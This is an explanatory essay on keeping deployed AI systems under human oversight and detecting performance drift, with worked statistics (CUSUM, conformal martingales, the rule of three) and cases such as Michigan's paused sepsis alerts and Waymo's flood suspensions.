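The runway pilot meets this condition most easily. The display only gives information, so the pilot can ignore it without pressing a button, and the captain has the authority to go around. An airline could still weaken that authority by asking for an explanation after every go-around but never after a bad landing that ended safely.

Software can have the same effect. If a doctor can accept an output with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the extra work is a penalty for rejecting, even if nobody is ever disciplined. It would be fairer to ask for occasional explanations of both acceptances and rejections.

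Reviewers also need to know what happens after they disagree with the AI. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which developed a checklist from two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), found that staff had no clear route for resolving such disagreements. Workforce preparations were less complete at launch than those for data protection and purchasing. Two deployments are too few to represent the NHS, and the study did not formally test whether different assessors scored consistently. Still, a doctor who rejects an output without knowing who will resolve the disagreement may find it easier to accept the next one.

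### What happens after launch

Human oversight set up during development can lapse after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch.

Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen or what counted as "formal". The claim that oversight "vanishes" also goes beyond the finding, because a hospital may have oversight arrangements that its published study doesn't mention, and doctors may still check outputs informally. The result is still a reason to ask hospitals about their arrangements.

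Clinicians also cannot realistically do all the overseeing. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that an endoscopist may be unable to inspect the training data, change an update or detect drift alone. It therefore makes developers responsible for validating updates and documenting limitations, healthcare organisations for local evaluation and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting each output in the patient's circumstances.

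### How to stop review becoming a formality

Critics argue that reviewers will eventually approve almost everything. A doctor who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, so checking it thoroughly will usually seem a waste of time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds that a human in the loop is not enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors, don't have enough time, or face too many recommendations.

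Experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Improving a model could therefore lead its reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors, because errors would be rarer.

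One reply is the blind second reading, in which the person reaches a judgement before seeing the model's. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends a limited version for AI scribes, which draft medical notes from a consultation. For about one note in 20, the clinician writes a short version first, then compares it with the draft. At a clinic that photographs 10,000 skin lesions a year, clinicians could assess 500 of them before seeing the model's assessment. On the aircraft, the pilot could fly every twentieth approach with the display off while the system recorded its estimates for later comparison. This would keep the pilot in practice and give the developer evidence from approaches the display had not influenced.

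Blind readings are slow, and if errors are rare, a small sample will contain very few. The organisation can instead insert test cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 inserted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%.

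The organisation must remove test cases before anyone acts on them, so a false runway position belongs in a simulator, not on a real approach. Test cases should also resemble the model's actual mistakes, because a reviewer who catches absurd errors may miss plausible ones. Adding many test cases makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. This could be a benefit if the tests are permanent, but a one-week test would overstate how well reviewers normally catch errors.

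### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Organisations can also measure how often reviewers override the system. *A Relational Framework* and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* both list override rates among the things to monitor. Many hospitals may lack the data to do this. In Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), 84% of respondents said human overrides were not captured consistently. The source is a market-research press release issued with an AI advisory firm, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

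A very low override rate could mean that the model is almost always right or that the reviewers have stopped checking. If two clinics each review 10,000 outputs and override 20 of them, the first explanation could be true at one clinic and the second at the other.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 20 | 400 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 18 | 18 |
| Correct outputs the reviewers wrongly override | 2 | 2 |
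| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 384 |

Clinic A's reviewers catch 90% of the errors, while Clinic B's catch 4.5%. Both clinics have the same override rate, so a manager who saw only that rate would think them equally safe. Setting a target for overrides wouldn't help, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

The clinics need to find out how many accepted outputs were wrong. Each could have a second doctor judge a random sample of 500 of those cases without seeing the model's answer or the first doctor's decision. A second doctor who made no mistakes would find about 19 errors in Clinic B's sample and probably none in Clinic A's. Real doctors make mistakes, so a third would have to settle disagreements, but a difference this large would still be easy to see.

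An individual reviewer can't do this from personal experience alone. Suppose a pilot flies 100 approaches a year and notices every error the runway system makes. At the original error rate of 1.45%, the pilot would see three or more errors in about 18% of years. When haze becomes more common and the rate rises to 3.7%, the pilot should expect three or four errors a year. A pilot who sees three errors this year can't tell whether the system has become less accurate or the year was unlucky.

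## Can drift be detected before it causes harm?

Someone who sees results from the whole fleet can notice a worsening error rate sooner than a single pilot can, but perhaps not soon enough to prevent harm. The case for continuous validation by the developer depends on timely detection, because a developer can't fix a decline it hasn't noticed. The case for automatic monitors depends on it too, because checks on single outputs can miss a change in the mix of outputs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats a test on the whole stream as a complement to such checks. Outside assessment can work without fast detection if conditions change slowly enough for occasional review.

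Suppose the runway detector normally misses the runway on 2% of approaches, and a change in conditions raises this to 4%. The fleet makes 200,000 approaches a year, or about 550 a day, so the change causes 11 extra misses a day. If an assessor reviews the records once a year, the change will have lasted six months on average before the review and caused about 2,000 extra misses.

Most of those misses will harm nobody, because the pilot can see the runway. A test on the inputs can sometimes detect drift before errors increase. A test on the errors can detect it only after they increase, but that may still be before the pilot fails to catch one.

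### Tests that need only the inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of one measurement, such as image brightness. For each brightness level, the developer calculates the share of reference images and the share of recent images that are darker than that level. The test uses the largest difference between the two shares. If nothing had changed, a difference of more than about six percentage points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time with 1,000 images in each sample.

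Images can also change in ways that no single number reveals. Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole images, or the values they produce inside a neural network. The developer chooses a formula, called a kernel, that gives similar images a high score, and then calculates:

*MMD² = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the recent sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples*

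The result is close to zero if the recent and reference images come from the same distribution. It rises if the recent images resemble one another more than they resemble the reference images.

Neither test needs the runway's true position, so the developer can run both as soon as the images arrive. In their usual form, both assume that the images within each sample are independent. A thousand frames from ten approaches are not independent, because frames from the same approach look alike, so either test may raise an alarm merely because one approach was at dusk.

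Large samples cause a different problem, which is excessive sensitivity. With 100,000 images in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference of only 0.6 percentage points, which may have no practical importance. Naveed and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of drift monitoring, along with distinguishing real drift from seasonal variation and noise. For example, a reference sample collected in summer could produce an alarm every autumn.

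The main weakness of input tests is that they can flag changes that do no harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a simulated example in which points are first spread evenly over a square and later cluster towards one corner. The correct class for each point depends on which side of a curve it lies. A model that has learned the curve well still classifies the points correctly, although an input test would detect a large change.

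An input test can also miss drift that causes errors. With the longer lens from the earlier example, the estimated distances are wrong but the images look normal, so the test has little to detect.

Developers use input tests anyway, because they often have nothing better. An earlier review by much of the same team, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), explains that changes in inputs and predictions serve as proxies for performance when the right answers are unavailable. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, think signals from inside the network can also be useful substitutes. They cite a study in which software for finding bowel polyps detected significantly fewer at a new hospital or under different lighting. A monitor that recognised the new lighting could have warned doctors on the first day.

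Another suggested way to check a monitor is to test whether it recognises artificially altered images. This takes little effort, but it shows only that the monitor can detect a change, not that its alarms coincide with worse performance.

### How many errors it takes to notice a rise

To test performance directly, the developer needs labels, the correct answers for cases the system has already handled. For the runway detector, these could come from satellite positioning. With these labels, the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence that the error rate has risen.

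In the runway example, the test compares a miss rate of 2% with one of 4%. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each miss adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the score. A correct detection is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one lowers the score by −ln(0.96/0.98) = 0.0206. The score never falls below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline.

The developer also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A threshold of ln(10,000) = 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 labelled decisions before a false alarm. Fourteen misses in a row would trigger the alarm from a score of zero, but a rise from 2% to 4% is much less obvious. At a 4% miss rate, the average change in the score for each decision is:

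*0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079*

Statisticians call this average the divergence between the two rates. Dividing 9.21 by it gives an average detection time of roughly 1,160 labelled decisions, or almost 12 days at 100 labels a day. In that time the whole fleet has about 130 extra misses, but only about 23 of them are among the labelled approaches, because the developer labels fewer than one approach in five.

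The size of the rise makes a large difference. The table assumes the developer sets up the test for the rate that actually occurs.

| Miss rate rises from 2% to | Labels needed | Days at 100 labels a day | Extra misses across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,160 | 42 | 230 |
| 4% | 1,160 | 12 | 130 |
| 8% | 175 | 2 | 60 |

A small rise therefore causes more extra misses before detection than a large one, because it goes unnoticed for so much longer. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a related result for a different test: the larger the increase in the model's average loss, the shorter the expected delay.

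The guarantee of 10,000 decisions is very cautious in this example. If the normal rate is exactly 2%, a false alarm would take more than a million labels on average, which is decades at 100 a day. A developer willing to accept one false alarm every 10,000 labels could lower the threshold to about 4 and detect the rise to 4% after roughly 400 labels. But the lower threshold leaves little room for mistakes about the normal rate. If that rate is really 2.5%, the lower threshold gives a false alarm about every 2,500 labels, while the higher one still gives fewer than one every 30,000.

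CUSUM also requires the developer to specify the new error rate in advance. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises standard tests like this for making very strong assumptions about the data before and after a change, when in practice people usually don't know what the change will look like.

For changes of this size, monthly review can be almost as good as continuous testing with CUSUM, provided that it uses recent labels. If the assessor looked at the same records every month and recognised the change at the next review, the average wait would be 15 days and the fleet would have about 170 extra misses, compared with 130 with CUSUM. Yearly review is weaker mostly because the reviews are too far apart.

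### When labels arrive late or only for some cases

These figures assume that the developer gets each label on the day of the approach. If it takes two weeks to collect and process the recordings, the fleet has another 154 extra misses in the meantime. In general:

*extra errors = N × d × (L + n/r)*

Here *N* is the number of decisions a day, *d* is the rise in the error rate, *L* is the label delay in days, *n* is the number of labels the test needs, and *r* is the number of labels a day. A better test reduces only *n*, so if *L* is much larger than *n/r*, the developer would gain more by getting labels sooner.

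Drift in the skin classifier is difficult to detect early. Suppose new cameras reduce its sensitivity from 90% to 80%, doubling the share of melanomas it misses from 10% to 20%. With the same alarm threshold as before, CUSUM needs labels for about 207 melanomas. If the company's customers photograph one melanoma a day, and a missed melanoma is discovered a year later, the alarm comes after about 572 days. By then the classifier has missed about 57 more melanomas than it would have with the old cameras. Continuous testing helps little here because the results are a year old when the developer tests them.

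Some labels arrive sooner, but they may come from the wrong cases. Doctors biopsy lesions the classifier flags but usually not those it clears. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and that the classifier wrongly flags 180 of the other 900 throughout. Before the change, biopsies find cancer in 90 of the 270 flagged lesions (33%). Afterwards, they find it in 80 of 260 (31%). The share barely falls, although the number of missed melanomas doubles from 10 to 20.

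To get labels quickly for missed melanomas as well, the company could ask specialists to examine a random sample of lesions. But if only one lesion in 50 is a melanoma, they would have to examine more than 10,000 to find 207. The company could reduce this number by sampling more heavily from lesions on which the classifier was uncertain and correcting for the uneven sampling, but it would still learn little about melanomas the classifier confidently cleared.

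*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses how to monitor a model's performance while limiting false alarms. Prediction-powered methods generally use another model to estimate the missing labels, then correct those estimates with a smaller set of real ones. Suppose a second model judges that the detector was wrong on 5% of 10,000 images. If people check 500 of them and find that the second model overstates the error rate by one percentage point, the corrected estimate is 4%. This can reduce the number of real labels needed if the second model is good, but some must still be recent because the second model may drift too.

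### Tests that people can check every day

Many standard tests are valid only if the developer decides in advance when to run them. Suppose the developer tests a new batch of images every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. The developer could make each weekly test stricter to compensate, but Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that simple corrections of this kind can be too conservative when the tests use overlapping data. Real changes then take longer to detect.

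Sequential tests avoid the problem because their guarantees cover every time at which somebody might look. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a method called a conformal test martingale, which works like an imaginary gambler betting that the data have changed:

1. The developer gives each new case a score, such as the right answer minus the model's prediction.
2. The software ranks the score among all the scores so far and converts the rank to a number *p* between 0 and 1. If the order of the cases carries no information, every value of *p* is equally likely.
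3. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on high or low values of *p*. A bet on low values multiplies the capital by 1.5 − *p*.

If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and capital that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If something changes so that every new *p* is 0.1, and the gambler has bet all the capital on low values, each case multiplies the capital by 1.4 and it passes 100 in 14 cases. The gambler doesn't know which way to bet, so Vovk and colleagues divide the capital between betting high, betting low and not betting, and move a little among the three after each case.

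The gambler tends to lose money while nothing changes, so after a long period without change the capital may take a long time to recover. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use a version of CUSUM that compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. This restores fast detection but weakens the guarantee, which now covers the average time to a false alarm rather than the chance of ever having one.

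### An experiment with wine

Vovk and colleagues tested their methods on records of Portuguese wines, each with chemical measurements and a quality rating. They trained models to predict the ratings of 1,000 white wines, used another 1,000 white wines to establish normal behaviour, and then switched to 1,000 red wines. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random selections. The table shows how many red wines CUSUM processed before raising an alarm at a threshold of 10,000.

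| Score | Model | Median delay | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest training wine | None | 29 | 27–31 |
| Rating minus prediction | Neural network | 55 | 45–72 |
| Rating minus prediction | Support vector regression | 156 | 102–297 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its direction | Neural network | 88 | 62–142 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its direction | Support vector regression | 721 | 303 to no alarm |

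The fastest score used only the chemical measurements and no quality ratings. It also revealed the least about harm, since it would react the same way to unusual wines even if the models rated them perfectly. The scores based on the size of the error are closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, but they were slower. With support vector regression, at least a quarter of runs produced no alarm within 1,000 red wines.

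The experiment is good evidence that these tests can detect an abrupt change within a few dozen cases without anyone specifying the change beforehand. It is weak evidence that they can detect haze becoming more common over a season, because the wines changed from entirely white to entirely red at once and every rating was available immediately. In some runs the capital eventually stopped growing because the red wines had become, in the researchers' words, "a new normal". A gradual change might similarly become part of the baseline before the capital had grown enough to raise an alarm.

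### Harmful and harmless change

Vovk and colleagues propose retraining when the test detects a change in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test may raise an alarm about a harmless change and its results depend heavily on the choice of score. Unnecessary retraining costs money, and in a certified system it could also take up an assessor's time.

Vovk and colleagues had partly anticipated this. If the score uses the model's errors and the model predicts well on the new inputs, the errors stay the same and no alarm follows. In their experiment, the evidence for an alarm also grew fastest for the neural network, which lost the most accuracy in the switch to red wine. This is a reasonable defence of error-based scores, but it doesn't apply to the fast score that ignored the ratings. Even an error-based score can react when errors change direction without getting larger.

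Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the developer chooses. They calculate an upper limit for the error rate before deployment and a lower limit for the error rate in service, which they update as labels arrive. The method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. Even if the developer checks after every label, the chance of ever raising an alarm when the rise is within the tolerance stays below a fixed level, such as 5%. They tested the method on simulated and real data. It can handle gradual drift because it doesn't require the service data to keep the same distribution.

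The method makes fewer assumptions than CUSUM, so it detects drift more slowly. The size of the test set before approval also limits what the developer can detect in service. Suppose the detector missed 20 of 1,000 runways in testing, and the developer tolerates a rise of one percentage point. The upper limit on the original miss rate is about 3.1%, so the alarm requires evidence that the rate in service exceeds 4.1%. A rise to 4% will probably never trigger it. With 200 misses in 10,000 test images, the upper limit falls to 2.3% and the alarm level to 3.3%, so the developer can eventually detect a rise to 4%.

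A change late in monitoring causes another delay, because the basic version of the test for drifting data uses the average error rate since monitoring began. If the detector has 10,000 labelled approaches at a 2% miss rate and the rate then rises to 4%, the average takes about 18,600 more approaches to reach 3.3%, or six months at 100 labels a day. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. As with CUSUM, the developer then has to consider the average time to a false alarm.

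Prinster and colleagues (2025) tried to make the alarms more selective. Their method, WATCH, extends conformal test martingales so that they adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise an alarm for more serious ones. This is close to what the runway developer needs, because mild haze and a detector that no longer recognises runways call for different responses.

### What practitioners can measure

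The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined the practical difficulties in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants described drift detection and the lack of good labelled data as barriers, and said that organisations need baselines for normal performance and thresholds for departures from it. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and some asked how to tell when a model has become stale.

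These questions are basic because CUSUM can't start without a normal error rate, and it loses many of its advantages if that rate is a guess. The NIST report is useful evidence that experienced people lack agreed answers, but it collects opinions and doesn't estimate how many organisations have each problem. It also concentrates on generative AI, such as chatbots, for which a right answer is often harder to define than the position of a runway. Engineers in aviation may therefore be better placed than the report suggests.

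One participant asked what happens to monitoring when people act on it quickly. Suppose pilots hear about the haze problem and stop using the display in haze. If the system then records no output on those approaches, the measured error rate falls and the detector appears to have recovered, although it is no better in haze. As with the blind readings, the system should keep recording its estimates while the display is off.

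The review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that monitoring often tracks what is easy to measure rather than what matters. Changes in input features are among the properties monitored most often in the 94 sources it covers. Only two sources monitor changes in the relation between inputs and right answers, which is the kind of drift the new lens causes. Fifteen sources report missing or late labels as a problem, and eight offer some way to address it. Nine report difficulty in measuring drift, and 18 address that. Tool makers appear to have put more effort into the part of the problem that needs no labels.

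These counts describe publications, and 39 of the 94 sources are websites for monitoring tools, so a company may measure more than it publishes. But the review contains little to reassure an aircraft manufacturer. Only one source covers models that run on local devices instead of central computers, and none of the evaluations it lists by industry are in aviation.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

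The best evidence would come from a field study that compared the methods on the same changes. Researchers would record inputs, outputs and eventual labels from systems in service, along with the dates of known events such as camera replacements and the start of a hazy season. They could then replay the records through each test, with thresholds fixed beforehand, and count the errors that occurred before the alarm and the false alarms the test raised. They would also compare these results with monthly and yearly reviews of the same records.

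Researchers would have to label cases that caused no alarm too, or they couldn't tell what the tests had missed. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking samples of both flagged and unflagged cases when labels or expert opinions become available. For the runway detector, researchers should also record whether the pilot noticed each error, because an early alarm is less valuable if pilots already catch nearly all the errors.

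If input tests usually gave a warning before errors rose and rarely gave false alarms, that would strongly support automatic monitoring of the stream. If they didn't, but labels arrived within days, the developer could rely on error tests. Where input tests prove unreliable and labels take a year, as they may for missed melanomas, neither the developer nor a monitor could guarantee timely detection. It would then be safer to pay experts to label regular samples and to limit the system to uses where a doctor checks the result anyway.

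A single company may not have enough harmful changes to measure how reliably a test detects them. If a test detects ten out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% (a one-sided 95% limit). To show that the rate is above 90%, the test would have to detect 29 out of 29. Few fleets or hospitals will have that many harmful changes in a few years, so several would have to combine their records, including records of changes that their monitors missed.

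## What should force revalidation when the model has not changed?

A drift test covers only the quantities that someone chose to measure, and other events can also weaken the validation evidence for a system. For example, a nurse may notice that a model's warnings no longer match the patients' conditions, or a mechanic may install a different lens. Reports of such events protect people only if someone is required to act on them. A revalidation trigger is an event or measurement that obliges someone to revalidate the system, and it can occur even when the model has not changed since it passed its tests.

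### The sepsis model that Michigan switched off

In early 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital was using the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* explains that the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital issued an alert at a score of 6.

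When COVID-19 patients arrived, nurses reported more alerts than they could cope with. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once pointed to a bacterial infection might now come from a virus, so the correct output for the same input had changed. The hospital's clinical AI committee decided to pause the alerts, and its chair, Karandeep Singh, co-wrote the letter.

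Singh also took part in a companion study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). It counted the alerts that a threshold of 6 would produce in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the counts by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
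|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Part of the change in the last column is harmless, because the hospitals had cancelled elective operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But if the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953, or 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise must come from sicker patients, from fevers that the model misread, or from both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they cannot separate the two. The letter describes the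 alerts as spurious but does not give the number of false ones.

Pausing the alerts was still reasonable. Nurses can respond to only so many alerts, even accurate ones, and hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis. The hospital may also have lost little by pausing them. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in an external validation at a large academic centre, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

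A simple weekly chart of the share of patients with an alert might have given an earlier warning than the nurses did. Across the 24 hospitals, that share was already rising one week after the first case and had reached 15% a week later. The number of alerts was a worse signal because it had barely changed after the first week. A single small hospital would have seen noisier figures.

### Eight triggers outside the product

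The pandemic was sudden and obvious to everyone at the hospital. Other triggers are easier to overlook, and the person who notices one often lacks the authority to order a revalidation.

| Trigger | Who sees it first | Who can demand action | A rule or standard that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm | The monitoring team | The developer's safety manager | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems |
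| Repeated fallback use | The operator, from the system's logs | The developer | UL 4600, through its safety performance indicators |
| Incident or near miss | The pilot, driver or nurse | The regulator | EU Regulation 376/2014, on reporting aviation occurrences |
| New site or user group | The organisation extending the use | Its governance committee | Article 26 of the EU AI Act, on representative input data |
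| Altered sensor or procedure upstream | Maintenance or IT staff | The system's owner | 10 CFR 50.59, which also covers procedures in a nuclear plant's safety report |
| Reviewers' loss of skill | Instructors and examiners | The employer or licensing authority | EU aircrew rules, under which pilots' ratings expire |
| New knowledge of a hazard | Researchers or another operator | The regulator | Part 21, under which EASA issues airworthiness directives |
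| Elapsed time | The certificate holder | The body that issued the certificate | Article 44 of the EU AI Act, which limits how long certificates last |

ISO/IEC 42001 and UL 4600 are voluntary standards, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Even a binding rule does not help if the person with authority to act never hears about the problem. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report concerns, and to tell them afterwards how those concerns were handled.

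**Altered sensors and procedures.** These changes are easy to miss because whoever makes them may not know that a model depends on what they are changing. A routine update to a hospital's record system can redefine a variable that a model uses. Skin classifiers' accuracy can change if clinics start drawing on patients' skin with surgical markers. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that IT departments routinely flag every institution-wide change upstream of a model, and that clinicians report local changes IT may miss, such as a new form.

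**Repeated fallback use** can be a warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI systems that act physically, notes that frequent activation of a safety filter can mean that safety margins are shrinking, even if no single activation is a failure. It also recommends recording near misses and "unsafe successes", in which a machine completes its task dangerously.

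The developer can also count how often the fallback works. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) updates an aircraft system's risk assessment from the number of times the system successfully disengages its learned perception when it needs to. Suppose the original evidence was equivalent to 99 successes in 100 attempts, and in service the system succeeds in 48 of 50. The combined record is 147 of 150, or 98%, so the estimated chance that a disengagement fails doubles from 1% to 2%.

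**Loss of skill.** If an assurance case relies on a pilot to catch wrong positions, a decline in the pilot's skill undermines the case just as a decline in the model would. The fall in detection among Polish endoscopists may be an example of such a loss of skill.

**Incidents, new sites and new hazards.** Waymo, the driverless taxi company, encountered all three in San Antonio. WSOC-TV's *Waymo pauses operations in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the company began operating there in February 2026. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in the city, and the water swept it into a creek. The incident revealed a hazard for the rest of the fleet. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles followed.

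Waymo issued a software update, but a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes the wider pause that followed in May. On 18 November, two cars blocked traffic on flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo suspended service there at about 11 a.m., according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company paused again five days later, at 4 a.m., because storms were forecast.

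A weather forecast is a better trigger than a stranded car because it comes earlier. Many other triggers are also known in advance, such as an airport's plan to repaint its runway or a clinic's order for new cameras, so the owner can revalidate before the change. Even after pausing service, Waymo still needs evidence that its cars can cope with a flooded street, and the trouble in Atlanta suggests that a repair made after an incident needs as much testing as the original software.

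**Elapsed time** should force revalidation because changes can go unnoticed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. In the paper's example of 100 patients, 11 of whom have sepsis, the model misses one more case and raises seven more false alarms than it would for patients from its own period.

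*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography model at two London screening services in 2023, in which the model did not affect any woman's care. The researchers had used data from 2016 to set the model's threshold for recalling a woman for further tests. After about two weeks, the model was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers then raised the threshold. In their separate analysis of older scans, the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor from the same manufacturer.

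### Linking each assumption to a response

Besides a list of triggers, revalidation needs rules for how bad a change has to be and how quickly to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that designers specify five things for each condition they monitor: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the problem. The table applies this scheme to the runway system, using illustrative numbers.

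| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approach is within the ODD | Bank angle, ten times a second | Over 10° in the last 2,500 m | Withhold the position before the next update | Pilot |
| Haze affects at most 10% of approaches | Airport weather reports, weekly | Over 10% across 30 days | Recalculate the average error rate within a week | Developer's safety manager |
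| The camera matches its calibration | Distance compared with satellite positioning, every approach | Median difference over 3% across ten approaches | Turn off the display and inspect the camera before the next flight | Airline's maintenance manager |
| The monitor seldom rejects outputs | Monitor's log, weekly | Display withheld on over 5% of approaches in a month | Examine the rejected images within two weeks | Developer's safety manager |
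| Pilots can land without the display | Approaches flown with the display off, monthly | An instructor judges two of the last ten poor | Complete a training flight before using the display again | Airline's head of training |
| The assurance case covers every known hazard | Incident reports and research, weekly | One credible report of a hazard it omits | Assess the hazard within two days | Developer's safety manager |

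The third row would catch the replacement lens. The fifth row is less precise because it depends on an instructor's judgement, but it is the only check on an assumption the whole safety argument relies on.

Designers can set a deadline by estimating how much harm would accumulate before it. If the share of approaches flown in haze rises from 5% to 30%, the average error rate rises by 2.25 percentage points, which is about 12 extra errors a day for a fleet making about 550 approaches a day. With a one-week deadline, that adds up to about 86 extra errors, and with a one-month deadline, about 370. A week may be acceptable for a display that the pilot can check against the view, but it would be far too long if an autopilot followed the same output.

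*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) provides a list that is useful for checking whether such a table is complete. The paper describes a system that uses a wing-mounted camera and a neural network to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the runway's centreline while it taxis, which was tested in a flight simulator. The list divides what the monitor should check into the safety of the whole system, its performance, the network's performance, the environment and planned use, and known failures. It does not include human skill because the aircraft has no pilot.

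Regulators have not set the thresholds for revalidation. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review of standards and research, concludes that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or relies on processes led by developers and operators. Developers and operators may therefore set the thresholds themselves, although they would have to pay for the response when one is crossed.

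### How many clean approaches are enough?

Once a trigger has forced a revalidation, somebody has to decide how much evidence would restore the claim. Suppose the claim is that the runway system shows a dangerously wrong position on at most one approach in 100,000. For a failure this rare, the best record a developer can usually hope for is one with no failures at all. The earlier limit of roughly 3/*n*, known as the "rule of three", is the highest failure rate compatible with such a record. It comes from four steps:

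1. If each approach fails with probability *p*, and the approaches are independent, the chance of *n* approaches without a failure is *(1 − p)ⁿ*.
2. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore where *(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)*, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly *−p*, so *p ≈ 3/n*.

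To show that the rate is at most one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean approaches. A fleet that makes 200,000 a year would take 18 months. Showing a rate of at most one in ten million would take the same fleet 150 years, so flying alone is not a practical way to establish that claim.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 474,000 approaches, including the one that failed. Discarding the failure and restarting the count would be wrong unless the developer has found and removed the cause and can justify treating the repaired system as new.

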